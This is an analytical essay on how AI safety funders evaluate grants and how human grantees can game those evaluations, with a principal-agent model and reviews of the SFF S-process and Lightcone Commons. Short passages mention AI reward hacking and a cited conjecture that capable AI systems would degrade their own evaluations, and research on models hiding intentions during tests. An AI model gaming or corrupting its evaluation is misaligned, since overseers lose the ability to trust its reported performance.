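# Evaluation designs that resist gaming by AI safety grantees

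## How AI safety grants are judged and how the judging can be gamed

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, including human extinction. Much of it happens in small nonprofits and university labs that depend on grants. Funders want to reduce risk but cannot see how much a grant reduced it, so they look at *measures* that stand in for risk reduction, such as papers, citations, hires or meetings with legislators. A grantee can learn to raise a measure without reducing any risk.

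A funder can defend against gaming in several ways. It can judge grants by many weak measures together, or hide and change its criteria. It can ask grantees to record in advance their *theory of change*, the steps by which a project is supposed to reduce risk. It can also pay for independent audits after the work ends, or reward grantees who report failure candidly. How much these defenses matter depends on how much money is at stake and how closely anyone can examine how it is spent.

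### Who pays for the work

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. In 2025 Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million, and it plans to spend more than $1 billion on the field in 2026. These figures come from *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit whose main funder is Coefficient. The guide's writer also used to work at Coefficient. The 2025 figure is Coefficient's own, which it supplied privately and had not published by August 2026.

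Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, and older documents still use that name. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It directed over $1 billion across several causes, including AI safety, in 2025 (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*) and was on track for $2 billion in 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). If both plans hold, AI safety will take about half. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, received a single grant of $36 million in November 2025.

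No other AI safety funder comes close to that size. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the "S-process", which combines the separate valuations of a panel of "Recommenders". It expected to distribute $34.92 million in 2025 (*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025). For 2026 it estimated $20 million to $40 million, including rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). The Long-Term Future Fund takes applications year-round for AI safety and other work on the long-term future. Newer funders are similar in size or smaller. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals run with Macroscopic Ventures, offers about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million.

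Much more money may come from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic's founders have promised four-fifths of their fortunes to philanthropy, according to 80,000 Hours, and the foundation attached to OpenAI has assets in the hundreds of billions. Nan Ransohoff of Stripe estimated that the two companies' stock-market listings would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Spending 10% of that each year would come to roughly $40 billion, which Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, compared in his interview with Smith to "four or five Gates Foundations a year". 80,000 Hours reports a range of $37 billion to $100 billion from the same forecaster. These estimates cover all charity, and nobody knows what share AI safety will get.

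AI safety grants also depend on share prices. Chen (2026) noted in November, in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, that Anthropic had gone public. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI too, in which case a crash in AI shares would shrink their money along with the new money from Anthropic. A grantee could then lose its funding whatever its results.

Very few people decide where AI safety grant money goes. In March 2026, a former grantmaker roughly estimated, with low confidence, that 30 to 60 people worldwide work full-time investigating and recommending AI safety grants, or perhaps 70 to 90 including program leaders and advisers. If 30 to 60 people directed $1 billion a year, each would direct between $17 million and $33 million. That fits what Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, told prospective hires, which was that a new AI grantmaker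 there would likely move more than $30 million in the first year. One call for proposals can bring in 500 projects. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) wrote that as a Recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund he worked well beyond the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every promising application, and that "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable."

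### What a funder can and cannot see

More hours of evaluation would help, but they would not make risk visible. Everyone agrees that a charity handing out bed nets against malaria should count malaria cases, and the staff who deliver the nets will probably notice if cases fall sharply. An AI safety grant has no equivalent measure. The funder wants to know the grant's *counterfactual impact*, which is the difference between what happened with the grant and what would have happened without it.

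Suppose a grant lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9.99%. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, the grant saves about 800,000 lives in expectation, which is a very good return on a few million dollars. But detecting a difference that small with a conventional trial, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, would take around 140 million copies of the world with the grant and as many without it. A real funder can observe only one world, where it should expect no catastrophe with or without the grant.

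It is much easier to judge whether an organization would exist without a grant than whether its existence makes AI safer. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, described to 80,000 Hours a seed grant to two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab. She thinks a slower funder would probably have lost them, which is a reasonable judgment because both had other offers. Coefficient's own practice reflects the difficulty of judging the effect on safety. In global health, it aims for grants that do over 2,000 times as much good as giving the same money to someone who earns $50,000 a year, but it does not apply that multiplier to AI safety.

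According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety grantmakers judge grants by combining personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar past grants. They use numerical estimates only for narrow questions, such as how many people will attend a conference or whether a bill will get through Congress. Much of the information comes from the applicant, and the grantmaker checks it with the applicant's former colleagues and with neutral experts. The grantmaker then decides whether to attach conditions, such as giving further money only when the grantee reaches certain milestones. After making the grant, the grantmaker keeps in touch, sometimes once a year and sometimes every other week. When the grant runs out, the grantee usually asks for another. The *stakes* are higher the more the decision to renew depends on measured results.

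A research group's visible results are its papers and citations, other labs' use of its tools, the people it hires, and where its trainees end up working. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers that Coefficient first backed with $250,000 in 2019, reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. This is a better measure than most because it follows people for years after the program, but it doesn't show how many of them would have entered the field anyway.

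Policy groups are harder to judge. One advocate in the field has suggested that funders count meetings with politicians, events that politicians attend, favorable mentions in the mainstream press, endorsements that congressional offices quote in their press releases, and edits to bills. For groups that work on the courts, he also suggests counting citations of their briefs in judicial opinions. A count of meetings is easy to produce but doesn't show whether anybody changed their mind. An edit to a bill is much closer to the result a funder cares about, but several groups may have asked for the same edit, and each can claim credit for it.

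Failure is also hard to interpret. Philanthropists in this field often make "hits-based" grants, accepting many disappointments for a few very large successes, and 80,000 Hours concedes that this makes it hard to call any given grant a waste. A group with little to show after two years may have been a poor choice or a good bet that failed. The group's leaders know better than the funder which it was, and they have every reason to call it a good bet.

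### Three forms of gaming

A hypothetical group of ten people has a two-year grant of $4 million that covers nearly its whole budget. Most of them do alignment research, which means trying to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. The others write policy briefings for legislators and their staff. Everyone in the group cares about reducing risk. The group wants the grant renewed, and people will lose their jobs if it isn't.

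*Gaming* is effort that raises a measure without raising the value it stands for. This group could do it in three ways, which need separate names because a defense against one may not work against another.

*Effort shifting* means moving work toward whatever the funder measures. Suppose a group plans to spend two years on a hard problem, such as how to tell whether a model is concealing its intentions during tests. The work might produce one important paper or nothing. If the researchers believe renewal depends on publications, they can write four competent papers on easier questions instead. An auditor would find no false claims in their renewal application, even though they had made no progress on the hard problem.

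*Misreporting* means describing results as better than they are. For example, a group might list 40 briefings in its renewal application when its policy staff held 25 proper briefings and had 15 chats with congressional aides at receptions. It might also report that a bill contains a clause it recommended, but omit that three other organizations had asked for the clause first. This omission is much harder to catch because the application contains no false statement.

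The last form is *pitching to taste*, shaping a proposal to an evaluator's known preferences. Those preferences are often public. In the guide to its 2025 call for technical research, Open Philanthropy (2025) listed 21 research areas, marked its favorites with a star and those that would face a high bar with a dagger, and advised applicants who were choosing between areas to avoid the daggers. Publishing this is sensible, since it spares people from writing hopeless applications. It also lets the invented group redescribe a project it already planned to do in the vocabulary of a starred topic, without changing the work. Its proposal would be the same as one from a group that the guide had sincerely persuaded.

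The funder's power makes this last form more likely even when nobody intends it. According to 80,000 Hours, applicants may "bend over backwards" to follow a suggestion the grantmaker hardly cares about, and grantmakers must be careful not to make a passing thought sound like a condition of funding. Selection can also bring the field into agreement with the funder without anyone pretending, if groups that share the funder's views grow while others shrink.

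There is little testimony on how common gaming is, and it is mixed. 80,000 Hours warns that applicants may skew their data, stretch the truth or flatter, and one grantmaker it interviewed found compliments hard to believe for that reason. Another grantmaker, after two and a half years at Coefficient, found the problem much smaller than he had expected. He met some grifters, but most of the people he dealt with were relatively honest. Both accounts concern misreporting and flattery, not effort shifting, and grantmakers can count only the attempts they notice. I expect effort shifting to be the most common form of gaming, since it requires no lie and people can do it without admitting it to themselves, but nobody seems to have measured it.

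### Grading the evidence

Evidence about whether a defense works comes in four grades, set out here from the closest to AI safety grants to the most distant:

- Direct evidence is what happened when a funder used the defense on AI safety grants, including what grantmakers and grantees recall about it.
- Field trials elsewhere cover people in other lines of work whose real pay, funding or inspections depended on the outcome.
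- Laboratory experiments and simulations use volunteers who play for small sums, or computer models of funders and grantees.
- Theory works out what would follow if people responded to incentives in a stated way.

A grantmaker's recollection may be more relevant to AI safety grants than a randomized trial on schoolteachers, even if the trial is far more rigorous. Most of the defenses against gaming have almost no direct evidence behind them, so evaluating them usually means judging how well results from other settings apply. AI safety grants differ from those settings in ways that affect that judgment.

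There are few grantees, and some are hardly comparable, such as a research lab with 40 staff and a lone academic. In *The Flood*, Leicht counts only a handful of AI safety advocacy organizations in Washington. Suppose a funder did find 20 similar groups and tried a defense against gaming on ten of them. With the same conventions as before, the trial would reliably detect an effect only if the average treated group did better than about nine in ten of the untreated ones, which few reforms of any kind achieve.

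The outcomes of AI safety grants are slow to appear, and the one that matters, reduced risk, can't be observed. Researchers who study teachers can check whether higher scores reflect learning or drill by giving pupils a second test that nobody prepared them for. AI safety has no equivalent test. The closest substitute is an occasional event that shows how competent a group is. When a swarm of AI agents attacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside groups to analyze the breach, years after Coefficient had helped Redwood get started. Berger told Smith that the early bets "look quite prescient", and the episode supports him on the group's skill. But it doesn't measure how much risk the group reduced, and no funder could have made it a milestone in a grant agreement.

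Evaluators also know the people they evaluate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of that year's twelve Recommenders. Two of them, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, itself a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Mowshowitz, also on the panel, has served three times and publishes a long list of the organizations he favors. Grantmakers at Coefficient advise their grantees and help them find board members, which gives them some attachment to the grantees' success. This familiarity makes crude misreporting harder, because somebody on the panel will probably have heard what really happened, but it also makes it easier for applicants to tailor pitches to the evaluators' tastes. It also leaves funders with few potential auditors who understand alignment research and have no ties to the group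 under review.

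## A simple model of how a grantee divides its effort

Economists have studied effort shifting for decades, mostly in firms, where an employer pays for the part of a job it can see. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) gave the problem its standard form. George Baker worked out in 1992 what happens when the visible measure only partly matches what the employer wants, and his *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) described such measures by how distorted they are and how much risk they put on the worker. These results are theory about teachers, builders and salespeople, which is the most distant grade of evidence about AI safety grants. They are still useful because they show what a defense against gaming would have to change to work.

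The version below is the simplest. Gibbons and Kaplan, in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, credit it to Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie, who published it in 1994.

### Effort, value and measure

Suppose the hypothetical group of ten can spend effort in two ways. Real work, e₁, goes into the hard problem of telling whether a model is concealing its intentions. Polishing, e₂, goes into making the group's record look better, for example by splitting one result into three papers. The funder cares about the value V but sees only the measure P, which here is the publication record:

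V = f₁e₁ + f₂e₂

P = g₁e₁ + g₂e₂

One unit of real work adds f₁ to the value and g₁ to the publication record, while one unit of polishing adds f₂ and g₂. The group receives a base grant plus a reward of b·P, where b is the extra future funding it expects for each extra point on the measure, so a high b means high stakes. The model subtracts ½(e₁² + e₂²) from the group's payoff for effort, which makes each further unit of either kind harder than the one before.

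The group chooses the efforts that maximize its reward minus its cost. One more unit of real work adds b·g₁ to the reward and e₁ to the cost, so the group increases its effort until e₁ = b·g₁. The same reasoning gives e₂ = b·g₂. Neither f₁ nor f₂ appears in these results, so the group's choices depend on what each kind of work adds to the publication record, not on what it adds to safety.

The funder chooses b, and wants the largest surplus, meaning value less the cost of effort. With the group's choices filled in, that is:

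surplus = b(f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) − ½b²(g₁² + g₂²)

The surplus is largest when b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²). In *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, Gibbons (2001) writes this b as (|f|/|g|)·cos θ, where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the vectors f = (f₁, f₂) and g = (g₁, g₂), and θ is the angle between them. The surplus is then ½|f|²cos²θ.

A funder who could see value and pay for it directly would get e₁ = f₁ and e₂ = f₂, for a surplus of ½|f|². A funder with an imperfect measure can therefore get at most cos²θ of that surplus. In the model, the funder keeps all the surplus because it sets the base grant just high enough for the group to accept. It loses nothing if the arrows point the same way, half the ideal surplus at 45 degrees, and all of it at 90 degrees. The length of g doesn't matter, because a funder can offset an inflated measure with a smaller b.

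### Real work and polishing

Let real work be worth 1 per unit and polishing nothing, so f = (1, 0). Let polishing raise the publication record a little faster than real work does, so g = (0.6, 0.8). Then cos θ is 0.6 and the funder gets 36% of the ideal surplus at best. Other values of b do worse:

| Stakes (b) | Real work | Polishing | Measure | Share of ideal surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 27% |
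| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.6 | 36% |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 1.2 | 0% |

Doubling the stakes from 0.6 to 1.2 doubles both the real work and the measure, so the funder's reports look twice as good. But the surplus disappears, because the effort spent on polishing uses it up.

An evaluator can't detect the problem from the measure either. An ideal group that did one full unit of real work and no polishing would score 0.6. The group in the second row also scores 0.6 while doing about a third as much real work. In this model, a group facing the best possible b always scores exactly what the ideal group would.

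A measure that has tracked good work in the past may still be a poor basis for rewards. Gibbons, drawing on Baker, gives the example of a division's earnings and its firm's share price. The two may move together because the business cycle affects both, yet a bonus for earnings gives managers no reason to make long-term investments, which the share price also reflects. Similarly, citations to safety papers and real progress on safety might both rise in years when AI attracts more attention and talent. A funder couldn't infer from that correlation what researchers would do if their renewal depended on citations.

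Luck makes high stakes even less attractive. Some good papers go unread, and a small nonprofit could close after one unlucky grant period. In the older economic models of pay that Gibbons reviews, the best b falls as results become noisier and the worker becomes more averse to risk.

### Three ways to defend

The formulas leave a funder three things to change: the measure, the cost of gaming and the stakes.

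A funder can shrink θ by bringing the measure closer to the goal. A better measure with g = (0.8, 0.6) would raise the funder's share of the ideal surplus from 36% to 64%. Gibbons and Kaplan point out that a better measure may be worth buying, and this one would be worth up to 28% of the ideal surplus. A funder who spent more than that on reviewers would be better off with the crude measure.

A funder can also make gaming harder or riskier. If polishing were four times as taxing for the group as real work, the share of effort spent on real work would rise to 69% with the measure unchanged. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies the same idea for yes-or-no decisions. In its example, a school admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success, and parents respond by filling the attic with books nobody reads. In the paper's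 model, an applicant games the rule only if admission is worth more than the trouble of changing. This suggests that a grant renewal will tempt groups that expect to fall just short, since strong groups have no need to game and very weak ones would find it too much trouble.

Finally, a funder can lower the stakes. In the table, cutting b from 1.0 to 0.6 raises the funder's share from 20% to 36%, but each row still has four units of polishing for every three of real work.

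Each of the five defenses uses at least one of these methods:

- Judging by several weak measures can bring the overall measure closer to the goal, and it makes gaming costlier if a group has to polish several things at once.
- Hidden or changing criteria make gaming riskier, because a group may polish something that turns out not to count. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study a version in which the weights are random.
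- A theory of change recorded in advance brings the measure closer to the goal if the funder then checks the steps that matter. It also makes it harder for a group to claim later that it had intended whatever happened.
- Audits make misreporting riskier, and an auditor who reads the work closely is also a better measure than a publication count.
- Rewards for candor lower the stakes of a bad result, and they give the funder information it wouldn't otherwise have.

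### The case for lower stakes

Lowering the stakes could also replace the other defenses. If little depends on the measure, grantees have little reason to game it, and the funder can save the cost of auditors and elaborate criteria.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a strong version of this for a homeowner who hires a builder. The builder's care matters a great deal, but the homeowner can measure only whether the job finishes on time. The proof assumes that the builder doesn't mind working up to some number of hours, and that how tired the builder gets depends only on the total hours worked. For a flat fee, the builder will work those hours and divide them as the homeowner asks. With even a tiny bonus for punctuality, the builder will spend every hour on punctuality. A job done without care is worthless in this model, so the flat fee is best.

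The group of ten is probably more like the builder than the group in the table, which can polish more without doing less real work. Gibbons acknowledges that his simple cost formula leaves out tasks that compete for attention. An hour of polishing adds 0.8 to the measure and an hour of real work adds 0.6, so if the two compete for the group's hours, a group that cared only about its reward would do no real work at any positive b, and the funder's share would fall from 36% to zero.

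The effect of rewarding visible work therefore depends largely on whether it competes with the important work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a reward for measured work becomes more attractive when doing that work makes the unmeasured work easier. Writing papers may force researchers to find the holes in their own arguments, in which case some reward for publishing would help with the hard problem, though writing four easy papers probably wouldn't help.

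Some business practice fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that people who ran a McDonald's or Burger King franchise paid the company at most 10% of their sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned stores typically got no bonus for sales or profit. They argue that a bonus would make managers neglect the long-term value of a store they don't own. But the companies may have had other reasons for these arrangements.

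Funders can lower the stakes by making long unrestricted grants, which grantees can spend as they think best for several years. The group of ten would no longer need something to show every second year. However, five years at its current rate would cost $10 million, instead of $4 million for two. Much more would depend on the original decision, so applicants would have more reason to tailor their proposals to the funder's taste. The funder would also be committed for five years in a field where a research agenda can go out of date in two.

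Some people in the field argue informally for lower stakes for another reason. They suppose that each rejected applicant loses a little idealism and starts to wonder what grantmakers want to hear. Gaming would then rise with the number of rejections, and a funder with more money would face less of it because it would turn fewer people away. If everyone had a guaranteed income, people would work on whatever seemed best to them. This is plausible for people who already care about AI safety, but larger sums may also attract people who never had that idealism. Nobody seems to have tested the argument. A funder could start by checking whether applicants move toward its starred topics after a first rejection.

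The main objection is that weak incentives also protect poor work. Prendergast (1999), reviewing studies of pay in firms, reports that output responds strongly when pay depends on performance. Gibbons cites a windshield installation company that switched from salaries to payment per windshield. Output rose because people worked harder and because the new pay attracted workers who did well under it. For grants, the effect on who does the work may matter more than the effect on effort. If the group of ten is bad at research, a five-year unrestricted grant gives it money that a better group could have used.

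But Gibbons also warns that few jobs are as narrow and easy to monitor as fitting windshields. The objection is strong for conferences and training courses, where a funder can count much of what it wants, and weaker for research on deceptive models. Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice on designing jobs suggests a compromise in which one person does the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another does the rest, with weak ones. A funder could tie a conference organizer's renewal to attendance and fund researchers on trust. The two grants would have to go to different organizations, because one organization holding both could move staff toward the grant with stricter terms.

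A grantmaker can also attach low stakes to the measure and still keep the overall stakes high. At the manufacturer Lincoln Electric, Gibbons notes, about half of a worker's pay was a bonus based on a supervisor's opinion of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. Similarly, a grantmaker who reads the papers closely can refuse to renew a group that publishes often but learns nothing. Relying on this kind of judgment seems better than using a formula or giving unconditional money, as long as the grantmaker has time to read and judges well.

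### What the model leaves out

The group in the table cares only about its reward, but most people who work on AI safety care about much more. Suppose the group values real progress half as much as the funder does. With no stakes, it would do half a unit of real work and no polishing, giving the funder 75% of the ideal surplus. The best b would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 and raise the share to 84%. Keeping b at 0.6 would give the funder 75%, the same as with no stakes.

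A funder that can recognize such people should therefore rely less on a measure that grantees can raise by polishing their work. The advice changes when the measured work is itself valuable. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) considers companies that want both profit, which they can measure well, and social impact, which they can't. It argues that a company may do best to appoint a manager biased toward impact and then strongly reward profit, since the bias keeps the manager from neglecting impact. By the same logic, a funder could safely reward useful software tools if it chose researchers who would work on the hard problem anyway.

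Caring about the goal may reduce effort shifting without ending it. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the 1991 model to AI systems that respond partly to their evaluation and partly to the goal their designers intended. They prove that, under their assumptions, any weight on the evaluation leaves too little effort for whatever the evaluation misses. This is a mathematical result, but nothing in the formula is specific to AI systems, so it could also apply to grantees.

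The model also leaves out reputation. Researchers want the respect of colleagues, who can often tell a shallow paper from a deep one, so they have a reason to do real work that a publication count would miss. The funder's reputation matters too. A funder may promise to renew a group for good work that no contract can define. Gibbons calls this a relational contract, and it holds only while each side would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Grantees in AI safety have few other funders to turn to, so a dominant funder may lose little by breaking such a promise, and a group that suspects this will go back to polishing.

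The model also leaves out effort spent on influencing the evaluator. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention related research on how people in organizations divide their time between politicking and productive work. Part of the problem can be added to the model as a third kind of effort. If a unit of effort spent lobbying the grantmaker added 1 to the measure and nothing to the value, the funder's best share in the example would fall from 36% to 18%.

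The model treats g as fixed, but a persuasive group can change what the grantmaker looks for. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable AI systems would go from gaming their evaluation to degrading it. Human grantees can do something similar without bad intent, by convincing a funder that the work they do best matters most. If the funder agrees, the group's score will rise, but the funder can't tell from the score whether the group was right.

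## Judging by several weak measures at once

A funder that can't find one good measure can combine several weak ones. Papers, use of a group's tools, and edits to bills each track good work only loosely, but a group has to do something different to inflate each of them, whereas real progress may raise them all. This protection fails if a group can inflate several measures with the same action, and a funder may not notice when that happens.

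### The average of several measures

In the single-measure example, a unit of real work raised the group's score by 0.6, a unit of polishing raised it by 0.8, and the funder got at most 36% of the ideal surplus. Suppose the funder now rewards the average of n measures. A unit of real work raises every measure, and therefore the average, by 0.6. Each measure has its own kind of polishing, which raises that measure by 0.8 and doesn't affect the others, so a unit of it raises the average by only 0.8/n.

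The funder's best share is the squared effect of real work, divided by the sum of the squared effects of every kind of effort. The n kinds of polishing contribute n × (0.8/n)², or 0.64/n, which gives:

share = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.64/n)

Two measures give the funder 53% and five give it 74%. The best stakes also rise, from b = 0.6 with one measure to about 1.2 with five, so a funder with a good set of measures can let more money depend on them.

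Adding a second measure has a larger effect if polishing and real work compete for the same hours. A group that cared only about its reward would switch from doing no real work to doing no polishing, because an hour of polishing now adds 0.4 to the average while an hour of real work adds 0.6.

But polishing one measure usually improves others too. A good writer can improve the group's papers, its policy briefings and its renewal application in the same week. If one kind of effort raises every measure by 0.8, it raises the average by 0.8 however many measures there are, and the funder's share stays at 36%. In a more realistic case, half of the 0.64 comes from a skill that helps on every measure, and half from tricks that each work on only one. The share is then 0.36 / (0.68 + 0.32/n), which never reaches 53%.

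| Number of measures | Separate polishing | Half shared | One skill raises all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 53% | 43% | 36% |
| 5 | 74% | 48% | 36% |
| 20 | 92% | 52% | 36% |

Twenty measures that share half their error are, taken together, slightly less accurate than two that a group must game separately. Before adding a sixth measure, a funder should ask which of the first five a good communications officer could raise together.

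The formula also assumes that real work raises every measure. Four measures that are polished separately give the funder 69%. Adding a fifth that responds only to polishing cuts this to 64%, so a longer list can be worse than a shorter one.

### Average, lowest score or overall judgment

An average lets a group make up for a weak score with a strong one, so the group has reason to look for the measure that is easiest to inflate. If one of the five measures is three times as easy to inflate as the rest, the funder's best share falls from 74% to 52%.

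A funder can prevent that by rewarding only the lowest of the five scores, because raising the score on the easy measure then earns nothing while the others are lower. The share is then 70%. A weighted average could do equally well, but only if the funder knew which measure was easy and gave it a weight of less than 3%. When all five are equally easy to polish, rewarding the average and rewarding the lowest score lead to the same effort.

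The lowest-score rule can penalize good groups for bad luck. If each of five measures independently has a one-in-ten chance of coming out badly for reasons outside the group's control, a good group has a 41% chance of at least one bad score. The rule also penalizes specialists. A lab that does excellent research but never talks to legislators would get nothing from a funder that includes edits to bills among its measures.

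In an overall judgment, a grantmaker considers all the measures and decides without a formula. The grantmaker can notice that three papers report the same result, which a count of papers would not show. But one person now interprets all five measures, so a group that learns the grantmaker's tastes can raise its ratings on all of them at once.

For the hypothetical group of ten, a funder might choose these five measures:

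| Measure | Cheap way to raise it |
|---|---|
| Papers accepted at conferences | Split one result into three papers |
| Other labs' use of its tools | Ask friends at those labs to install them |
| Former trainees still in AI safety after two years | Pick trainees who were going there anyway |
| Clauses in bills that match its advice | Recommend what other groups have already asked for |
| An outside researcher's reading of its best paper | Choose an easy question and write it up beautifully |

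Good writing helps a group do well on the papers and the outside reading, and friends in the field help it do well on the tools and perhaps the outside reading too. The trainee measure looks the most independent, since it depends on the choices of people who no longer work for the group. Progress on detecting concealed intentions would raise the research measures but not the bills measure, so the funder would do better to judge the policy staff separately than to average their results with the researchers'.

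The rules differ in how they treat an honest failure. If the group spent two years on the hard problem and got nowhere, it would do poorly on the average and worse on the lowest score. A grantmaker who read its notes could still renew its grant, but might also renew the grants of groups that had wasted the two years. If the group had written four easy papers instead, its average would be strong, and probably only the outside reader would object.

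### Several judges instead of several measures

A funder can also treat people as its measures. Each judge is a flawed instrument, and a pitch that pleases one may leave another cold. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process is the most developed version of this in AI safety. It works as follows:

1. Each Recommender draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do. Three numbers have been enough to set a curve: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money does no good, and how sharply the curve bends in between.
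2. The funder, Jaan Tallinn, draws similar curves for the Recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct the next dollar.
3. The software takes a small amount, such as $1,000, and passes it to the Recommender whom the funder currently values most. That Recommender's curves send it to the applicant with the highest value for the next dollar.
4. Both curves move along by that amount, and the software repeats the step until the money runs out.
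5. Everyone can see the simulated result, argue about it and revise their curves before the final version.

Suppose a Recommender has $200,000 to direct. She values the first dollar to the group of ten at 10 and the first dollar to a rival at 8, and both values fall in a straight line to zero at $400,000. The group gets the first $80,000, at which point its next dollar is also worth 8. The two then share the rest, and the group ends with about $133,000. If the group persuades her that it could use $800,000, the value of each further dollar to it falls half as fast and it ends with about $185,000, although she thinks no better of its work. An applicant can therefore gain by exaggerating how much money it could use, and the exaggeration would work on every Recommender who believed it.

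After its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund also used the curves to simulate larger budgets, and it published the results for other donors. Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, would have received $220,000 of an extra $5 million and $1.21 million of an extra $15 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the process generally favors whatever at least one Recommender is excited to fund, which differs from averaging the judges' views. In that round, the Charter Cities Institute received $119,000 although two Recommenders publicly disendorsed the grant. The rule suits unusual projects. If each of twelve judges independently has a 30% chance of seeing the merit in a strange but good proposal, there is a 99% chance that at least one will see it but only a 4% chance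 that a majority will.

The same arithmetic helps a group that is good at pitching. If each of the twelve judges has a 10% chance of falling for an empty proposal, the chance that at least one does is 72%. Adding judges raises that chance, unlike adding measures to an average. The funder has to rely on other protections: a judge who is fooled can spend only her own allocation, her colleagues can try to talk her out of it, and the funder can reduce her share before the round closes.

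Alongside its human judges, the fund uses an average called the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which gives every Recommender's curves equal weight. In the 2025 round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Mean directed $676,000 to the research nonprofit FAR AI, while the three tracks of human Recommenders together directed $243,000. The Mean directed nothing to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, while the six-person Main Track directed $46,000 and the three-person Freedom Track directed $1,561,000. These figures overstate the disagreement, since a Recommender has less reason to give once somebody else has paid. Conflict-of-interest rules may also explain part of the gap, since the institute's two leaders sat on the Main Track.

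### Lightcone Commons and gaming by the judges

In 2026, Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, opened the method to any donor giving away at least $100,000 a year. His *Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes a quarterly round in which donors can follow any mixture of evaluators, bring their own, or choose grants themselves. He expected the first round to total $15 million to $25 million, including $10 million from Tallinn if other donors matched it and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz. The grants were due around October 23, 2026, so the platform has no track record yet.

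Habryka describes the rule as an ordered list. An evaluator funds the best project until the next one looks equally good, then funds both until a third does too, just as the curves do. Evaluators who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets. If two evaluators with equal budgets want to give it $100,000 and $150,000, each pays $50,000 of the first $100,000, and the second evaluator pays the last $50,000.

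Judges can game this too. The less enthusiastic evaluator could leave the project off her list and save $50,000 for a favorite that nobody else likes, and the project would still get its $150,000. The S-process creates the same incentive, because whoever pays for a popular applicant has less left for everything else.

People who have served as judges mostly say that gaming is manageable. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Mowshowitz concedes that participants can game the system somewhat, but he thinks they can't do it without being obvious, and that honest play works well enough. He adds that the Survival and Flourishing Fund is unusually good at getting people to cooperate and at shutting out those who don't. He has direct experience, having served four times, though he is also an evaluator on the new platform. His account suggests that the protection is mainly social. A dozen people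 who meet repeatedly and want another invitation can keep one another honest, but a growing platform with no required meetings may find that harder.

*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* raises a different worry, that Recommenders compete for the funder's trust and will therefore say what the funder wants to hear. Habryka replied that evaluators with different worldviews criticize one another, while the staff of a foundation share a reputation and so have reason to present a united front. This is persuasive if the critics have time to read the applications. Evaluators on his platform also earn 2% of the money they direct, which gives them another reason to please donors.

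*SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by a Recommender in that year's round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), reports that he was asked to score his interest in 150 to 200 applications in an hour, or about 20 seconds each. He thinks he read none in full, and says that colleagues often relied on AI summaries. The fund's operator replied that Recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of the roughly 200 proposals and divided up the closer investigations.

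Judges who rely on the same summaries are easier to game, because an application that summarizes well will impress all of them, just as good writing raised every measure in the example. Lightcone Commons has a similar weakness, since its staff give each application star ratings before the evaluators see it. By default, evaluators can also see one another's funding orders, which helps them criticize one another's judgments but also makes copying easier. A platform could keep evaluators more independent by asking them to record a first ranking before they see anyone else's.

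The judges also know each other. Habryka's first seven evaluators include two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares and Mowshowitz have also judged for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Tallinn funds both programs. A rumor about a grantee, or a friendship with one, can therefore affect several judges at once. If half the variance in each judge's errors is shared with the others, averaging twelve judges protects the funder less than averaging two independent ones.

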